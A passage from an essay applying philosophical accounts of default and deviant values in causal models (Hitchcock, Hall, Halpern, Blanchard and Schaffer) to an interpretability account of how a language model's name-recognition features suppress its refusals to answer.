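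The claim about Haiku also depends on which system we choose. Refusing to answer about strangers is inertial behavior if the system is the model in a chat, but if the system is the model alone, the chat format is one of the forces acting on it.

### Default and deviant values

Hitchcock (2007) adds defaults to causal models in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*. A causal model is a set of variables with equations that determine some of them from others. For example, r = 3 − 5K determines the refusal score r from K. Hitchcock labels some values of each variable "default" and the others "deviant". A default value is one we would expect without information about intervening causes, and it is typically a state that sustains itself.

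Which state counts as the default can depend on the theory being used and on the starting point. In everyday thinking, a person stays alive unless something happens, but a physiologist, who knows how much effort staying alive takes, might treat death as the default. In a model of the story of Lazarus, whom Jesus raises from the dead, the starting point makes being dead the default. Hitchcock also counts the normal working of the digestive system as a default, so a default need not be an absence.

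Two of Hitchcock's poisoning stories show why equations alone may not be enough. In one, an assassin poisons a victim's coffee, and a backup would have done so if the assassin had not. In the other, an assistant bodyguard puts an antidote in the coffee and a friend then adds poison, so that the assistant can take credit for a rescue. The friend would not have added the poison without the antidote. With a suitable choice of variables, both stories have the equations

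B = 1 − A and E = the larger of A and B

| Variable | Assassin story | Antidote story |
|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | The assassin poisons the coffee | The assistant adds the antidote |
| B = 1 | The backup poisons the coffee | The friend does not poison the coffee |
| E = 1 | The victim dies | The victim survives |

In both stories, A is 1, B is 0 and E is 1, and E would still be 1 if A were 0. Yet people readily agree that the assassin caused the death, while many (not all, as Hitchcock notes) deny that the antidote caused the survival. The stories match only because the second reverses the coding of B and E, much as U reverses K in the toy circuit. This reversal obscures that not poisoning and surviving are defaults.

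Hitchcock's proposal uses this difference. A network of variables is self-contained if every variable in it takes a default value whenever all its causes within the network do. In such a network, A caused E if and only if E would have been different without A. The antidote story is self-contained, because without the antidote there is no poison and the victim lives. The victim survives either way, so the antidote did not cause the survival. In the assassin story, the assassin's inaction is a default, but it leads the backup to poison the coffee, which is deviant. The network is therefore not self-contained, and the test does not apply.

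Ned Hall, also writing in 2007, used defaults differently. Hall lets us simplify a situation by returning some events to their default states, as long as the result still obeys the equations. On Hall's account, C caused E if E depends on C in one of these simplified situations. If we remove the backup from the assassin story, the death depends on the assassin's poison.

Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, replace the two labels with a ranking of possible situations by how normal they are. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) summarises the rule. Counting C as a cause of E requires a situation without C in which E does not happen, and that situation may not be less normal than the actual one. The more normal the best such situation is, the stronger the cause. "Normal" covers both what usually happens and what ought to happen.

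In Halpern and Hitchcock's example, a neighbour does not water a holidaymaker's flowers in hot weather, and the flowers die. They would have lived if the neighbour had watered them. People who accept the same equations for this case can still disagree about whether the neglect was a cause, because they can differ about what is normal. Someone who thinks that neighbours do not normally water other people's flowers can exclude the situation in which the neighbour waters them, and the neglect is then not a cause. If the neighbour had promised to water them, watering would be the more normal course, and the neglect would count as a cause.

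The toy circuit gives similar results. For Michael Jordan, K = 1 and the model answers. It would have refused if K had been 0. If most questions concern famous people, K = 0 is the less normal situation, so the rule excludes it and recognition does not count as a cause of the answer. Recognition does count if most questions concern strangers.

In *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013), Halpern and Hitchcock accept that this makes judgments about causes partly subjective, but regard the equations as an objective core. They also allow for pairs of situations where neither is more normal than the other.

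### Removing what blocks an effect

Several of these cases are examples of what philosophers call double prevention, in which one event prevents a second event that would have prevented a third. The striatum stops the pallidum from inhibiting the thalamus, and the organizer stops BMP4 from blocking the formation of nervous tissue. If Lindsey and colleagues are right about Haiku, recognition of Michael Jordan stops the "can't answer" features from blocking "Basketball".

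Philosophers dispute whether double prevention is causation. Suppose a fighter pilot shoots down an enemy plane that would have stopped a bomber many miles away. The bombing depends on what the pilot did, but no process runs from the pilot to the bombs. Maudlin reports that Hall distinguishes two concepts of causation, dependence and production, and that double prevention is typically not regarded as production. Jonathan Schaffer's counterexample is a gun. Pulling the trigger removes a catch that was holding back a spring, yet nobody doubts that pulling the trigger causes the shot.

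Maudlin answers that we judge guns by the coarse rule that a gun does not fire unless something acts on it. Under this rule, anything that regularly makes it fire counts as a cause, however the mechanism works. Hitchcock leaves the dispute open but explains why such cases seem different. They usually involve what he calls parasitic dependence, in which an effect depends on an event only because another process is already under way.

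The result of applying Hitchcock's test to Haiku depends on which value of one variable is treated as the default. Let K be 1 if recognition occurs, R be 1 if the "can't answer" features are active, and W be 1 if the model answers. In a chat, R = 1 − K and W = 1 − R. Let K = 0 and W = 0 be defaults. If R = 0 is also a default, then leaving K at 0 makes R deviant, so the causal network is not self-contained and the answer depends on recognition only parasitically. On Hitchcock's view, this kind of failure points to a missing variable, which here is the chat format that activates the features. If R = 1 is the default instead, the network is self-contained and recognition is a straightforward cause of the answer.

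The claim that the features are on by default is an assumption of the second analysis, so the verdict that recognition caused the answer is not evidence for that claim.

### Causal models without defaults

Blanchard and Schaffer (2017), in *Cause without Default*, argue that causal models do not need to label some states as defaults. When two stories seem to share the same equations but get different verdicts about what caused what, they hold that at least one of the models is too crude. They also argue that norms influence people's causal judgments through general psychological biases about which alternatives come to mind, and that this influence is not part of the concept of causation.

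One could distinguish the two poisoning stories without calling any value a default by modelling them in more detail. The model of the antidote story would include a variable for the antidote neutralising the poison, which happens only if both are in the cup. The assassin story has no such event, so the two sets of equations would no longer match. It is hard, though, to say in advance which variables a good model must include, rather than choose them to fit the verdict.

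Fischer (2020), in *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, defends defaults on different grounds. Two people may accept the same causal model and still disagree about the cause, as with the neighbour and the flowers. Fischer concedes that, as a description of how people actually reason, this seems open to Blanchard and Schaffer's reply that the model needs adjusting, so the new argument concerns how people should represent such a disagreement. *Causation, Production, and Dependence* goes further by making the list of default values one of the five components of a causal model.

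Blanchard and Schaffer's position has a practical advantage for neural networks, because the equations of a transformer are completely known and a researcher can compute the effect of any intervention without calling any activation a default. The researcher needs the label only for a simplified account that leaves out most of the variables, such as "it refuses unless it recognises the name".

### A transformer against each criterion

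These fields support default claims in different ways.

| What makes it a default | A clear case | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Stable equilibrium | A neuron's resting potential | The voltage does not return after a small push |
| Outcome without a named signal | Nervous tissue without BMP4 | Cells become skin although the signal is blocked |
| Statistical normality | A neighbour who does not water the flowers | Most neighbours do |
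| Functional normality | Working digestion | The process is not what the system is for |
| The questioner's interests | A window considered with or without its wall | Nothing about the system itself |

An ordinary transformer fails the first criterion because its forward pass ends without settling. A looped model does settle, but on a state that depends on the prompt. A head attending to an attention sink comes closer, but only as one component on one input. Text generation as a whole can be self-sustaining, since a model that has repeated a sentence several times often keeps repeating it. One could test refusals for something similar by writing the first few words of an answer for the model and checking whether it goes back to refusing. If it did, that would show the refusal is stable against those words on that prompt.

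The residual stream has inertial behavior in Maudlin's sense, since it stays the same unless a layer adds to it. Without any additions, the output would depend only on the last token, as in a transformer with no layers. In a chat, that token is often a formatting marker, which is the same whether the question is about Jordan or Batkin. The inertial output would then be the same for both names. But that output may be neither a refusal nor an answer, and training gives us no reason to expect it to make sense.

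A transformer can meet the second criterion if the claim names the signal. "This model refuses to answer about people in a chat if recognition is absent" has the same form as the claim about embryos, and researchers can test it. The frog experiments suggest two precautions. The first is to remove the signal in several ways. Biologists had more reason to trust their result because diluting BMP4, blocking its receptors and adding proteins that bind it all led to nervous tissue. Comparable methods for a language model would be setting the recognition features to zero, copying their values from prompts about strangers and using prompts without any name. The second precaution, suggested by the role of FGF, is to state which other signals remain. In Haiku's case, the chat format is one of them. A claim about what happens without any signal is harder to test because different ways of making an input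 uninformative can lead to different outputs, as the fallback experiments show.

Statistical normality is the easiest criterion to meet, though only for the prompts that researchers have counted.

Functional normality depends on what developers trained the model to do. If they wanted it to decline whenever it lacks the facts, crediting Andrej Karpathy with a paper he did not write is a malfunction, however often the model makes such mistakes. This criterion can therefore conflict with the statistical one, and it describes the developers' intention rather than the model's circuitry.

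Any system meets the last criterion, because it depends only on the person asking. A developer who wants fewer needless refusals may treat answering as normal and look for what causes refusals, while someone worried about invented facts may treat refusing as normal and look for what prevents it. Both can use the same equations, and neither choice helps predict what the model will do with a new prompt.
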